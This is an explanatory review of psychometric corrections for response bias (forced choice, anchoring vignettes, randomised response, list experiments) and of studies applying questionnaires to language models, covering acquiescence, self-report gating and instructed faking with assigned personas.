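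Kreitchmann and colleagues compared forced choice with a statistical correction of ratings. Psychology students answered the same statements in both formats. The correction used a random intercept for acquiescence and four extra items to measure social desirability. The researchers judged both methods against the students' grades in a university entrance examination.

| | Ratings, uncorrected | Ratings, statistically corrected | Forced choice |
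|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Reliability of conscientiousness | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of openness with grades | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of conscientiousness with grades | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Neither method was clearly better. The statistical correction seems to have removed part of agreeableness along with social desirability. When the researchers applied it, the correlation between rated and forced-choice agreeableness, adjusted for unreliability, fell from 0.89 to 0.53. The correction also didn't fully remove acquiescence, perhaps because each trait had six forward-keyed items and only two reverse-keyed ones. Forced choice was less reliable, since 20 choices contain less information than 40 ratings. The correlations with grades come from only 85 students, who reported their own grades, and with so few people a correlation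 of 0.12 or 0.13 is indistinguishable from zero.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes show how someone uses a rating scale by having them rate fictional people on it. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then asked the same question about five fictional people without clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Moses, who has the least, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so differences in his ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

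Suppose one respondent rates herself 3, Moses 3 and Alison 5, and another rates himself 2, Moses 1 and Alison 2. Her self-rating is higher, but she places herself level with Moses, while he places himself level with Alison. The simplest correction records only each respondent's position relative to the vignettes. Two vignettes give five possible positions (below Moses, level with him, between the two, level with Alison, above her), and *J* vignettes give 2*J* + 1.

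If the ratings are continuous and free of noise, the same idea gives a formula:

corrected score = (self-rating − Moses's rating) / (Alison's rating − Moses's rating)

The first respondent scores 0 and the second scores 1. Adding a constant to all three ratings or stretching them doesn't change the score. The formula therefore removes extreme responding, which balanced keying cannot do. It even removes a shift shared by every respondent, because the vignettes supply a fixed zero and unit.

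The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone perceives the same level of the thing measured in a given character. Social desirability is likely to violate response consistency, because someone who wants to look influential has no reason to make Moses look influential too. If the second respondent had raised only his own rating, from an honest 1 to a 2, his corrected score would have risen from 0 to 1, and nothing in his answers would have revealed the exaggeration.

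King and colleagues' correction reversed the comparison between China and Mexico. Chinese respondents originally reported 0.67 standard deviations more political say than Mexican respondents, but after the correction they had 0.36 standard deviations less. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below the vignette character Moses. There was no independent measure of political say, but the corrected ranking is consistent with the fact that Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and nothing similar had happened in China.

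King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, and gave half of them an eye-chart test as an independent measure. The uncorrected answers differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the countries. The corrected answers put the Chinese respondents' vision 0.46 standard deviations below the Slovaks', and the Chinese respondents also did worse on the eye chart. The survey and eye-chart scales aren't comparable, so the test confirms the direction of the correction but not its size.

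Later tests have been less favorable. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* used data on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, from a World Health Organization study of ageing. The researchers tested response consistency by using objective measures of mobility and cognition to check whether people rated the vignettes the same way they rated their own health. Response consistency and vignette equivalence both failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in some and failed in others. In the ageing study's data on distance vision, from a partly different set of six countries, the vignette correction did not change the ranking of countries. Raw and corrected ratings both put Mexico second and Ghana fifth, while eye tests put Ghana first and Mexico last.

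Better vignettes may help, but adding detail to support one of the two assumptions can undermine the other. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which concerns patients' quality of life, explains that a detailed description helps everyone understand a character in the same way. The same details can make the character seem unlike the respondent, who may then apply a different standard. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures in place of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

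### Randomised response and the list experiment

Sometimes respondents know the truth and use the scale normally, but don't want anyone to learn their answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for this case in 1965. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Each respondent uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability *p* it selects the statement "I have evaded tax", and otherwise "I have never evaded tax". The respondent says only whether the selected statement is true.

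A "yes" can come from an evader who got the first statement or from a non-evader who got the second. If *π* is the share of evaders, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives Warner's estimator:

*π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.7 and 42% "yes" answers, the estimate is (0.42 − 0.30)/0.40, or 30%. Only half of the people who said "yes" are evaders (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 out of 0.42), so a "yes" is weak evidence that a particular person is one. Setting *p* to 0.5 would protect respondents completely, but the answers would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

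The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest respondents, a direct question would estimate a rate of 30% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Warner's method has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it would take about seven times as many respondents to match the direct question.

In a list experiment, half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The others see the same four plus "I have evaded tax". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the estimated rate of evasion is the difference, 0.3, or 30%. This estimate is imprecise. If counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 people, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 42%. The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and it doesn't protect an evader for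 whom all four harmless statements are true, because an honest answer of five reveals the evasion.

List experiments and randomised response estimate a rate for a group and cannot correct one person's answer, so the best check is a group whose true rate is on record. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro found one in Mississippi, where voters had rejected an anti-abortion measure in 2011. When they asked people directly how they had voted, the share admitting to a "no" vote was well below the official count. The list experiment gave a more accurate estimate, and randomised response gave the most accurate of the three.

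The results are less impressive when researchers can check individuals' answers. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled six studies in which researchers knew each respondent's true status. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% for other ways of asking. Many people evidently concealed the truth despite the protection.

Respondents who ignore the instructions also cause errors, which can make the estimate too low or too high. If the true rate is 30% but one person in ten says "no" whatever the spinner shows, the share of "yes" answers falls from 42% to 37.8% and the estimate drops to about 20%. If nobody has evaded tax but one person in ten answers at random, "yes" answers rise from 30% to 32% and the estimate is 5%, all of it false positives.

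False positives can raise estimates of embarrassing behaviour, so a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate, although these methods are commonly judged as if it were. In 2018, Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann tested the accuracy of such estimates with several thousand online workers, who played dice games in which they could cheat for money. The researchers could identify cheating from the games. None of the versions of randomised response they tried reduced misreporting compared with a direct question. One version, the crosswise model, pairs a sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, and the respondent says only whether the two answers are the same. It produced many false positives, which partly explained its higher estimates.

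### Conditions for success

The clearest successes are King and colleagues' eyesight comparison and the Mississippi vote. In the eyesight study, respondents judged fictional people and themselves by similar enough standards that their ratings of the fictional people could be used to correct their self-ratings. The correction was unreliable where people judged themselves by a different standard. In Mississippi, some voters apparently feared exposure, and randomised response removed much of the reason to. Forced choice removes only part of the reward for exaggerating, and reduces faking by a similar fraction. Desirability scales leave the motive in place, and a coached respondent can change the answers that the correction relies on.

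In both successes, the respondents also knew the answer. Voters remembered how they had voted, and people knew whether they could recognize a friend across the road. A spinner can make it safer to answer honestly, and a vignette can show what a "3" means to the respondent, but neither can supply an answer the respondent doesn't know.

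## Questionnaire surveys of many models

The largest questionnaire studies of language models have no independent measure to check answers against, as surveys of people sometimes do with an eye test or a vote count. They can show how much of the difference between models comes from response style and whether anything consistent remains after a correction, but not whether what remains is accurate.

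Early studies had found acquiescence in individual models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reported that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". *MindShift* (2025), which used the MMPI, excluded one small model because 96% of its answers were affirmative. Measuring how much of the variation comes from such habits requires many more models and a questionnaire with balanced keying.

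### Five human traits in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with 40% to 60% of the items for each trait reverse-keyed. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people who had answered the same items. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, which anyone can download, and ranged in size from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

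The table gives the correlation between the forward and reverse means for each trait. The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same number to every item.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
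| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

On every trait, the correlations are positive for models and negative for people. This implies that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. For neuroticism, the standard deviation of the bias is about 2.3 times that of the trait across models, while among people the standard deviation of the trait is about 3.2 times that of the bias.

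To test whether mishandled negation produced this pattern, Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. No correlation changed by more than 0.08, so mishandled negation does not explain the pattern, although models could misread reverse-keyed items in other ways.

Some models are biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. This is evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the main cause, because sycophancy should push every model towards agreement. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would also make some scores less accurate. A model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and other kinds of task, so researchers should estimate it on the instrument they want to correct.

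More capable models are less biased, but the improvement is limited. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between size and the amount of bias was between −0.14 and −0.25 depending on the trait, and never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because noise in individual people's answers also looks like bias. Across all the instruments suited to the comparison, the average bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models, and 0.09 for the averaged answers of the human sample.

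### What the correction left behind

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 instruments that measure attitudes to risk. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. In the lottery tasks, reverse keying means that the risky option is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", so a preference for risk can be distinguished from a preference for one label.

Together with the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, in which the share of reverse-keyed items ranged from zero to half. The larger that share, the less consistent the models appeared. The correlation between the share and the average correlation among items was −0.95. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated 0.61 on average and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments,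 the average correlation among items fell to about zero. People's answers became only somewhat less consistent as the share rose (a correlation of −0.41), and their average correlation among items remained well above zero on balanced instruments.

The additive model explains why. If *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items, then after flipping, the average covariance between two items is approximately

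*T* + (1 − 2*p*)²*B*

where *T* and *B* are again the variances of the trait and the bias. With no reverse-keyed items this is *T* + *B*, so bias counts fully as consistency. With half the items reversed it is just *T*. In the earlier example, where *T* was 0.16 and *B* was 0.64, the covariance would fall from 0.80 to 0.16. On a short balanced scale it falls slightly further, to *T* − *B*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items. This can be negative when the trait variance is small, and alpha did turn negative on some instruments, reaching −0.52 on one task.

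Correction with balanced keying removed the bias but left almost no consistent trait. Psychometric correction assumes a trait underneath the distortion. For most models, the corrected score was close to the midpoint, which may reflect an absence of signal rather than a moderate personality.

These statistics describe differences between models, so if post-training had made every model equally calm, *T* would be zero and the items would not correlate, even though each model was consistently calm. The corrected neuroticism scores should then cluster well below the midpoint, but Meyer and colleagues found most models near the midpoint on all five traits. A shared personality therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation of these statistics, though it could be part of it for the proprietary models.

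The choice of items can also change a model's profile. When Meyer and colleagues scored the same model separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, they got noticeably different profiles, even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. An evaluator could therefore make a model look more or less anxious or reckless by choosing which items to include.

These findings may not generalize far. Half the open-weight models have about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and ten proprietary models are too few for separate statistical tests. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume the respondent has a body and a social life. The method also counts social desirability as part of the trait, so some of the remaining 10% to 19% of the variation may be differences in how flatteringly the models describe themselves.

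Finally, each model answered as a single respondent in its default state, and models can respond quite differently when playing a character. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the age, job and other details of particular Lithuanian employees and had them answer workplace questionnaires as those employees. The models were on average only 0.24 human standard deviations more acquiescent than the real employees. In all 31 models they checked for this, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. Many of these models were newer and larger than most of Meyer and colleagues', so the assigned character may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result suggests that models can handle reverse-keyed items when the prompt tells them whom the items are about.

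Those answers still had a response style, but a different one. The models avoided the ends of the scale, and a typical respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the real employees. Balanced keying doesn't correct that kind of compression.

### Do models lean towards "yes" or "no"?

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the direction of the bias. Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, classification tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish, rather than asking for self-reports. Braun asked each question as a neutral choice between two options, as a plain yes-or-no question, and in versions beginning "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree".

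In English, changing the neutral question to a yes-or-no question increased the number of negative answers for all five models, by 31% to 203%. Braun also found more "no" answers to the "Do you disagree" version in four of the five models, and concluded that models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The result for "Do you disagree" depends on a questionable comparison. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?" means that the sentence is a definition. But Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had said, in the neutral version, that the sentence was *not* a definition.

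The "agree" and "disagree" versions are a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, so half of its answers should be "yes". In Braun's English data, the share of "yes" answers was 49% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 65% for the other four models. By this measure, GPT-4o has almost no bias and the others lean towards "yes". The higher shares could also be partly due to the four models ignoring the "dis" in "disagree".

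*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". This agrees with the two-sided bias reported by Meyer and colleagues. Human acquiescence has a typical direction, but researchers can't assume one for language models and have to estimate it for each model and each question format.

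### Dimensions drawn from the models' own answers

Meyer and colleagues looked for human traits. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) instead gave 50 models a wide range of questions, from 45 questionnaires, to see how the models differed. A single component, which they named the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end of it agreed more readily with statements about inner experience and less readily with socially desirable ones.

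A follow-up by an overlapping group, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, argues that this dimension is a mixture of two, each produced by a different effect of post-training:

- *Persona installation* gives the model a warm and purposeful way of describing itself. Scale B measures the result with items such as "Even little things can make me happy".
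- *Attribution gating* discourages the model from claiming distress, loss of control or bad motives, although it still readily attributes them to people. Scale A measures how far the model does claim them, with items such as "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". A low score on A means strong gating.

Each scale has 24 items, and together they form the 48-item Pinocchio Inventory. Scores run from 0 to 1.

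The researchers first tested three versions of the questionnaire on 41 models: the original items, paraphrases of them, and items that expressed the same ideas through different examples. Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Across versions, scores on the same scale correlated 0.84, while scores on different scales correlated only 0.27. Answers to the original items correlated 0.93 with answers collected eight months earlier. The models' positions on these scales therefore don't depend much on the particular sentences used.

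Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the inventory to 206 open-weight models, of which 183 returned enough usable answers to score. The sample included 67 models tested both before and after post-training. Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. Scale A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Larger post-trained models tended to score lower on A (a correlation of −0.42), but size made little difference among models without post-training (+0.11). They suggest the reason may be that developers set stricter limits on their most capable models, but they had not predicted this pattern and want to see it replicated.

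Acquiescence may account for some of the rise in B. After post-training, the models agreed more with statements of distress and other flaws, by 0.09 to 0.20 depending on the topic, but also with the scale's reverse-keyed statements, which describe calm and self-control, by 0.22. Half the sum of these two increases estimates the rise in acquiescence, about 0.16 to 0.21. Because the scale has 20 forward-keyed and 4 reverse-keyed items, two-thirds of any such shift remains in the score. If the same shift applied to B, it would account for at least half of B's 0.20 rise. The response format also changed. Before post-training, the models could only output a number on the scale, whereas afterward most answered in their usual chat format.

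### Answering as oneself and as a typical person

The main evidence for gating comes from asking each item twice, once with a prompt that doesn't specify who is answering and once with an instruction to answer as a typical human would. Plisiecki and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions on the forward-keyed A items the self/human gap.

In the first group of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores rated the distress items at 0.19 for themselves and 0.47 for a typical person. The quarter with the highest A scores gave 0.54 and 0.58. The low-scoring models could give higher ratings, but did not do so for themselves. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 0.47 on A before post-training and 0.08 afterwards, while the gap between its two ratings rose from −0.02 to +0.37.

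The gap has a strong negative correlation with A, between −0.84 and −0.94 across the three versions. As the researchers note, this is partly automatic, because the gap is the rating for a typical person minus the rating for oneself, and A consists mostly of the rating for oneself. The ratings themselves are therefore better evidence than the correlation.

Accurate reporting and trained suppression would both produce a gap between a model's distress ratings for itself and for a typical person, because a system that had no distress should also rate itself lower. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model's denial is false. The before-and-after comparison shows that post-training changed the Qwen model's answers, but not which set of answers was closer to the truth. The earlier answers may have only imitated human text.

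### Adjusting the two scales for acquiescence

A and B should not be strongly correlated if they measure separate things. Their correlation across the 183 models was 0.36, but acquiescence raises both scores because only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. To adjust for it, Plisiecki and colleagues built an index from two pairs of opposing statements. One pair was "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", and the other contrasted being pleased with oneself with having little to be proud of. A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores high on the index.

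They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how A and B would correlate among models with the same index score *Q*:

partial correlation = (*r*_AB − *r*_AQ × *r*_BQ) / √((1 − *r*_AQ²)(1 − *r*_BQ²))

The raw scores on both scales correlate roughly 0.6 with the index. If both correlations were exactly 0.6, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.36 − 0.36, or zero. The actual partial correlation was 0.03, so acquiescence can account for almost all of the overlap between the two scales in this sample. The relation between A and the self/human gap barely changed, from −0.67 to −0.62.

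Plisiecki and colleagues caution that the index has only four items and that adjusting a correlation does not remove acquiescence from the scores. A short index is noisy, so it usually captures only part of the bias. The figure of 0.03 also combines models with and without post-training. Among models without post-training, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.26, so a good deal of overlap remained. Among post-trained models, it fell from 0.30 to 0.06. The researchers take this difference as a sign that post-training separates the two dimensions.

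Using feelings to measure acquiescence creates another problem, because a model that denies having any feelings will disagree with both "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". The index counts this as nay-saying, but the model is answering consistently and on the basis of content. Adjusting for the index may therefore remove some of the reluctance that scale A is supposed to measure. Pairs of opposites about something other than experience, such as whether the model's answers are usually long or short, would avoid this.

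### Anchoring vignettes

No published study appears to use anchoring vignettes to correct language models' self-ratings. The nearest work, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), provides a sample statement for each point on a rating scale, such as one from "Terrible" to "Excellent" experiences. But these statements are for converting written survey answers into numbers, and they do not show how a model uses the scale when it rates itself.

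This omission is surprising because vignettes could address several of the problems above. A researcher could ask a model to rate how often it admits uncertainty, and then to rate two fictional assistants, one that rarely admits it and one that constantly does. The vignette formula would then correct the self-rating for how the model uses the scale. If the model answered 5 to everything, the formula's denominator would be zero, so the researcher would see that the measurement had failed instead of getting a score of 3.0.

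The "typical human" condition works somewhat like a single vignette. In the figures above, models in the highest and lowest quarters on A differed by 0.35 when rating themselves and by 0.11 when rating a typical person. If we treat the 0.11 as a difference in how they use the scale, subtracting it leaves 0.24, about two-thirds of the original difference. This calculation is rough because a single vignette can correct for some models giving higher ratings overall, but not for some using a wider range of the scale.

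The vignette method also assumes that models judge themselves and others by the same standard, which they don't if the theory of attribution gating is right. Vignettes are therefore more promising for questions about ordinary conduct than for questions about feelings, where post-training may have given the model a special rule for talking about itself.

### No stable trait, or two reliable dimensions?

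Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistent traits, but Plisiecki and colleagues report two dimensions that are about as reliable as good human questionnaires. The most obvious reason is that Meyer and colleagues tested whether models differ along five dimensions on which people differ, while Plisiecki and colleagues started from the ways in which models differ and chose items that captured them. Models can differ consistently in how willing they are to claim feelings without differing consistently in extraversion.

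*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) supports this explanation. The study had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and emotional tone. It divided the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variation on average. A model's particular reactions on one quality were easier to predict from its own on the other qualities than from those of other models. This shows that models can have stable differences that are neither response bias nor noise, though the ratings are not self-reports.

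The difference in keying also matters. On the Pinocchio scales, one item in six is reverse-keyed, so (1 − 2*p*)² is 4/9 and 44% of the bias variance still counts as consistency. Their high alphas are therefore not strong evidence by themselves that the models were responding to item content. The comparison across versions is much better evidence. Both scales have the same keying, so acquiescence should raise the correlation between A and B about as much as it raises the correlation between two versions of A. The correlation between A and B was 0.27, while the correlations between versions of A averaged 0.84, a gap that is hard to explain unless the models were responding to content.

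The two studies may also partly describe the same behaviour under different names. A model that rejects both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because it denies having emotions gets a negative bias score from Meyer and colleagues, while Plisiecki and colleagues would classify it as strongly gated. This can't explain all of the bias, since many models lean towards agreement, and the bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire. But for proprietary models with strict training about claims of experience, some of what looks like nay-saying could be a consistent denial of having feelings. Comparing the bias on items about emotions and items about habits would help to settle this.

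Even if both dimensions are real, they may not be traits in the usual sense. Plisiecki and colleagues compare gating to socially desirable responding, except that the developer, not the respondent, manages the impression. They recommend the inventory for checking how models present themselves, but not for finding out whether models have experiences. Whether its scores predict what models do is a separate question. For a researcher who wants to know whether a model is ever distressed, scale A mostly measures the distortion. Correcting for it would require knowing what the model would report without the gating. Answers from before post-training can't supply that, because nobody has shown that they were accurate either.

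## Experiments with assigned personality profiles

A researcher who doesn't know a model's personality can assign it one. If researchers prompt the model to answer as a very anxious and slightly disorganized person, they know roughly what the answers should be and can check whether the questionnaire scores match that profile. They can also tell the model to exaggerate and measure how far the scores move.

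Okada and colleagues did both to find out whether forced choice reduces social desirability bias in language models, as it partly does in people.

### Fifty personas, two instructions and two formats

The researchers drew 50 sets of Big Five scores at random, using the correlations between traits that psychologists have found in people. They turned each score into a sentence of adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to indicate the level. The five sentences from each set made up a persona, and the researchers prompted the model to answer every question as that person would.

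The nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all date from 2025. Each model completed the questionnaire four times for every persona, twice with instructions to answer honestly and twice with instructions to give "a really good impression". Psychologists call this method instructed faking, and use it to compare the same respondent's answers with and without a reason to exaggerate.

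Under each instruction, the model answered once in each of two formats. In the rating format, it rated 60 statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the forced-choice format, it saw the same statements in 30 pairs and judged which one described it better and by how much, from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). These graded answers contain more information than a simple choice between the two statements, but they let a respondent answer 4, "about the same".

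### Matching statements for desirability

Forced choice does little to prevent faking if one statement in a pair is obviously more flattering. Okada and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 100 statements would be for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in random order, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings for each statement. The two models' averages correlated at 0.993. Both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones.

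After the researchers dropped two statements about voting, an optimization program chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98. It first made the largest desirability gap within any pair as small as possible. Then, without letting that gap grow, it minimized the sum of the squared gaps. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each of the ten possible combinations of traits had to appear three times. Five of the pairs show the range:

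| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully | 7.62 |
| Keep in the background | 4.70 | Do not like poetry | 4.63 |
| Worry about things | 2.70 | Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas | 2.63 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 | Dislike myself | 1.02 |

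The second row has the largest gap of all 30 pairs, 0.18 before rounding. The average gap is 0.03.

The match is less exact for people than these figures suggest. The 60 statements' desirability ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If models' ratings of statements also correlate 0.95 with people's, the two ratings of a statement will typically differ by about 2.9 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.9 points. This matters less when the respondents are models, although only two of the nine models supplied ratings.

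### Scoring the comparisons

Counting choices gives every respondent the same total, so it cannot show that Ana, in the earlier example, was higher than Ben on every trait. In *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares proposed scoring the answers with a model based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's framework for comparisons.

In a Thurstonian model, each statement has a utility, which measures how well it fits the respondent:

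utility = keying × slope × trait

The keying is again +1 or −1, and the trait is in standard deviations from the average. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

signal = (right utility − left utility) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the signal on about the same scale as a single utility. For graded answers from 1 to 7, each pair also has six thresholds, and the probability of an answer of *k* or higher is

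1 / (1 + exp(−(signal − threshold *k* − 1)))

where "threshold *k* − 1" is the threshold numbered *k* − 1.

In one pair, the left statement is "Worry about things", which is forward-keyed for neuroticism, and the right statement is "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", which is reverse-keyed for openness. If a persona has a neuroticism of 1.0 and an openness of 0.5, and both slopes are 1, the utilities are 1.0 and −0.5, so the signal is −1.5/√2, or −1.06. With thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the respondent favours the left statement 64% of the time, answers "about the same" 19% of the time and favours the right statement 17% of the time.

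Now suppose the same respondent wants to make a good impression. Both statements are unflattering, so this desire lowers both utilities by 2, to −1.0 and −2.5. The difference is still −1.5, so the probabilities don't change. In the rating format, however, the respondent would rate both statements lower, and its neuroticism score would fall from 1.0 to −1.0 while its openness score would rise from 0.5 to 2.5.

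The cancellation is exact only if the respondent penalizes both statements equally, but small differences in desirability have little effect. If the penalty is proportional to how far a statement falls below the neutral rating of 5, the two penalties here would be 2.00 and 2.06, and the signal would change by only 0.04. A respondent who has a particular audience in mind may see a much larger difference in desirability. *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response*, a paper on human respondents, reports slight agreement on an ideal answer even in the most closely matched blocks, where the desirability of the statements also varied with the job.

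### How far the scores moved

The instruction to make a good impression moved ratings of all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models. The shifts were much smaller with forced choice, and often close to zero.

The size of a shift here is the average change across personas divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Okada and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the questionnaire. With ratings, most models' shifts averaged above 0.5 across the traits. Forced choice lowered this average for every model, usually to below 0.5, though some models still shifted noticeably. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

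The improvement came with somewhat weaker recovery of the assigned profile. Okada and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between the assigned and estimated trait scores, counting 0.70 or more as strong and 0.50 as the minimum acceptable. Ratings often produced higher correlations, but most of the forced-choice correlations were still at least 0.50.

Some of the apparent reduction in faking could come from noisier scores. The effect is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so noise makes it smaller even if the average change stays the same. The lower recovery suggests that forced-choice scores are noisier. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the average honest and faked profiles for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also much closer together under forced choice. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes also makes the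 effects hard to compare with those found in people, which researchers usually express in standard deviations of the trait scores.

More seriously, an average shift of zero doesn't show that the faked answers are still informative. Suppose a model answering to look good treats the statements in each pair as equally flattering and answers 4 throughout. Every persona then gets roughly the same middling profile. Anxious personas look calmer and calm ones look more anxious, so the average shift is close to zero even though the answers reveal nothing about the personas.

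Okada and colleagues checked recovery because a format could reduce the shift just by destroying information about the traits. But they compared recovery in the two formats using the honest answers. Recovery under the instruction to fake would be the better test.

It would also show when forced choice is worth using. Suppose honest ratings recover a trait with a correlation of 0.90. If every respondent exaggerates by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.90, because a constant shift doesn't change their order. If a random half of the respondents exaggerate by 1.5 standard deviations, the correlation falls to 0.90/√(1 + 0.25 × 1.5²), or 0.72. A forced-choice questionnaire with a recovery of 0.70 would therefore rank respondents better than ratings do only if some exaggerated much more than others.

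### Why matched pairs lose information

The way the pairs were built is a likely cause of the lower recovery. A choice between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement normally depends on the sum of two traits, which lets the scoring distinguish Ana from Ben. Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to be mixed like this, and 12 of the 30 are. But all 12 contain a statement about neuroticism, the only one of the five traits for which a low score is desirable.

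If we score neuroticism in reverse and call it calmness, each of the 30 pairs contains either two statements that indicate high levels of desirable traits or two that indicate low levels. In the worked pair, worrying indicates low calmness and difficulty with abstract ideas indicates low openness. The answer depends on the difference between calmness and openness, not on their sum.

If all five desirable traits rise by one standard deviation and the slopes are equal, both utilities in every pair change by the same amount, so no answer changes. Exaggerating all five traits equally therefore doesn't affect the answers, but neither does a persona really having higher levels of all five.

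The correlations that Okada and colleagues used to generate the personas allow a rough estimate of this loss. With neuroticism reversed, all five traits correlate positively, and the average of a persona's five traits has a variance of 0.45, compared with 1 for each trait. If the answers contain no information about this average, even a noiseless questionnaire can recover each trait with a correlation of only about √(1 − 0.45), or 0.74. Real slopes are unequal, so the answers contain some information about the average, and 0.74 is not a strict ceiling. Still, the estimate suggests that part of the loss comes from the matching and would occur even if the models compared the statements perfectly.

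Okada and colleagues point to another possible cause. They used the same 60 statements in both formats, so the rating format collected 60 answers and forced choice only 30. They say this may have put forced choice at a disadvantage, and recommend that future studies use equal numbers of answers or equal amounts of information.

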